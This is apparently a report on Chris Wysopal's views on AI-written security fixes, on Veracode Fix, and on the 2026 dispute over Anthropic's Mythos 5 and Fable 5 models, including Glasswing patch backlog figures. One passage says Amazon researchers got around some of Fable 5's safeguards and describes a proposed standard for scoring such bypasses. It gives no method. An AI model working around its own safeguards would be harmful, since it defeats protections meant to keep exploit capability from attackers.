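Wysopal wants AI used first to repair code. He told Tanium in 2024 that companies already found more flaws in their own code than they could fix, so a tool that only finds flaws would add to the backlog. In 2026 he also argued that defenders should have the most powerful AI models, which are best known for finding flaws. How much those models help depends on how quickly people can fix the flaws the models find.

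### Letting AI write the fix

At Black Hat in 2024, Wysopal proposed having software find a flaw and recommend a fix within minutes, so that the developer only has to review and test the fix. He contrasted this with the usual process, which takes months. Someone finds the flaw, judges how serious it is and files a ticket, then a developer learns about that kind of flaw and repairs it by hand.

In his slides, Wysopal called the model that recommends the fix a "Fix LLM", trained on curated examples. Veracode already offered a tool that works this way, Veracode Fix. Veracode (2024) explained in a white paper that its model had learned from "reference patches", while ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot had learned from large collections of uncurated material. According to a later Veracode data sheet (2025), the examples include vulnerable code and its repaired version, and the tool also uses secure examples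 to build its prompts.

The data sheet uses log injection as its example. Veracode's static analysis finds where a user's text reaches the log, and the model proposes passing that text through Java's standard `URLEncoder` class first. This turns a line break into the characters `%0A`, so the user can no longer forge a new log entry. Models fail most log injection tasks in Veracode's tests, but here the scanner has already traced the data flow, so the model only has to write the fix.

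A developer who pastes the same program into a general chatbot gives it neither the scanner's findings nor the chosen examples. Wysopal told Dark Reading's *News Desk 2024* (2024) that a general-purpose LLM could fix some security bugs but was "not great at it".

With either tool, the developer still has to check that the patch removes the flaw and that the program works as before. `URLEncoder`, for instance, also turns spaces into plus signs, which could cause errors in another program that reads the log. In his slides, Wysopal told companies to ask how accurate a tool's fixes are.

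Veracode's best-known figure is its claim that Fix can offer a patch for 74% of the flaws Veracode's scanner finds in Java, but this doesn't measure how many of those patches work. In Forrester's *Veracode Fix Improves Mean Time To Remediate Flaws By 200%*, an insurance company's security manager praised the patches' "high probability of success", but this was one customer's impression rather than a measurement.

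*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* tested three general-purpose models on files containing 56 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and C# code, which the researchers had found with scanners and manual inspection. GPT-4.1 repaired 42, Claude Opus 4.1 repaired 43 and GPT-5 repaired 44 (75% to 79%). The researchers checked the results by hand and scanned the code again. In October 2024 the rate was about 50%, so Wysopal's low opinion of general models was fair at the time but is now out of date. The researchers also found that AI-written code was about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as developers' code, which supports his comparison with people more directly than Veracode's own tests do.

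The company in the earlier example creates 900 flaws a month and can fix 500 by hand. At a 75% repair rate, AI would fix 675 of the 900 and leave 225 for the staff. But nobody knows in advance which patches are wrong, so developers would have to review all 900. The backlog would stop growing only if reviewing a patch took less than about 30% of the time needed to fix a flaw by hand.

It is also unclear whether repair needs a specialised model. SC Media reported on tests at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT, a security research group, in which large general-purpose models fixed code better than smaller ones built for programming. The smaller models were not specialised in security repairs, so the tests did not evaluate Veracode's approach. Still, the scanner's findings and the good examples may matter more than the model, and a company could give those to any model.

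### What he tells companies to do

In July 2026 Wysopal said that companies should treat AI-written code like any other unreviewed code: "scan it, fix it, and never ship it blind." He wants developers' workflows to include fast tools that find and fix flaws, run as part of the pipeline, the automatic steps that build and release a program. A developer who gets a warning the same day still remembers what the code is for. His 2024 slides also recommended mentioning security in prompts, although later tests suggest that a general reminder helps only a little.

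Since a company can't fix everything at once, Wysopal would start with the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit. Veracode also recommends checking third-party components for known vulnerabilities and blocking malicious packages before they reach a developer's computer. Veracode sells tools for both, but the advice is sound whoever supplies them, since most of the critical security debt in its data is in third-party code.

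This routine would miss much of what Tenzai and Xint found in AI-built applications, because those flaws were in permissions and business logic. Someone who knows what the program is for still has to specify and test those rules.

### Who should have the most powerful models?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Through this effort, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic wanted the organisations behind critical software to fix its flaws before attackers had similar models.

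According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

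On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block most security work. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

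Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Wysopal signed early. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* named him as a signer when the letter had just over 40 signatures. It later had nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

The signers argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said the government had been alarmed by ordinary defensive work, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also do. They said defenders needed AI to repair both new code and decades of old code before attackers got to it. Because Chinese models that anyone can download were only months behind, they argued, the order would hold back defenders without stopping their adversaries.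 In *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, Poireault (2026) reported that they also wanted an open and scientific process for judging AI risks in future.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some of the signers of changing their story. In flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, he named four people, not including Wysopal, who had worked on a Cloud Security Alliance paper in April. That paper presented Mythos as a step change in the threat from attackers, and he pointed out that the alarm had helped to sell security products and training. Two months later, the same four signed a letter that called the capability commonplace.

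The criticism is about the signers' consistency, so the letter could be right even if some of them exaggerated in April. But its argument has a weakness, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little when the government takes one away. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other", SC Media reported. He also noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos.

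The letter's argument is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's research. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, which is hard to reconcile with "not uniquely good". Anthropic had an interest in both claims because it wanted the order lifted and sells the models.

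On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so developers got back a slightly less useful model.

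Wysopal repeated his position four weeks later, in Veracode's announcement of its July test results. "The right answer is not restricting access; it's transparent, evidence-based safety," he said. He didn't say what evidence would justify a restriction. Anthropic has begun drafting one possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily they could learn about it. A bypass that only reproduces what weaker models already do would score low on the first measure, which is close to the letter's reasoning.

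### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

In Project Glasswing's first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairs to those projects fell far behind the discoveries. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, preserved the figures Anthropic published on 22 May. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

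| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. In an average month, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws and maintainers patched about 100. The backlog grew because flaws were reported faster than they were fixed, as in Wysopal's argument about AI-written code, except that most of these flaws were already in the software before AI found them.

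In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before Anthropic publishes a flaw, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle security reports were overloaded. The first reason can't explain the November figures, because the 90 days for every flaw reported by 22 May had ended by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch in November.

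Some of the 5,087 reported flaws may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, so they may include false alarms. Security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but those include some flaws that a maintainer may reasonably decide not to fix.

Claude also overrates how serious the flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. A volunteer who leaves a minor flaw for later may be setting sensible priorities. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by May, or 14%, compared with 6% of all flaws.

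The data have problems too. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixed flaws in September while its dashboard showed 421. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already called the figures "fishy" in June and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Even by the higher count, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

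Companies repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that finds flaws and suggests patches, used a less powerful model to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these companies could change the code themselves, while most open-source fixes must go through volunteers. It did not say how many flaws the customers had found, so their repair rate is unknown. Still, the result and Mozilla's experience with Firefox both fit Wysopal's advice to build repair into a company's own workflow.

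Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and users are safe only after they install the new version. Companies also depend on these patches because their own programs contain many open-source components.

Finding a flaw can help before a patch exists, because a company that knows about it can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, and a private report doesn't help attackers. But an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaw independently, and doesn't have to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing or persuade millions of people to install it. So when both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers gain more until repair speeds up. Anthropic makes a similar point about the current period, and gives it as a reason for releasing its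 strongest models in stages.

This weakens Wysopal's position on access but does not refute it. If attackers will have comparable models within months, as the open letter argued, restricting access only delays them, and the delay helps only if defenders use it to make repairs. Glasswing's partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out. Mozilla used the time well, but most open-source projects did not have the staff to do the same.

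Anthropic has since tried to let defenders benefit from its strongest model without giving them direct access to it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026), it announced that Mythos 5 would run inside security products that return only results, such as a list of flaws or a suggested patch. It also set aside $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software. The credits can be used to draft patches, but not to pay maintainers for reviewing them.
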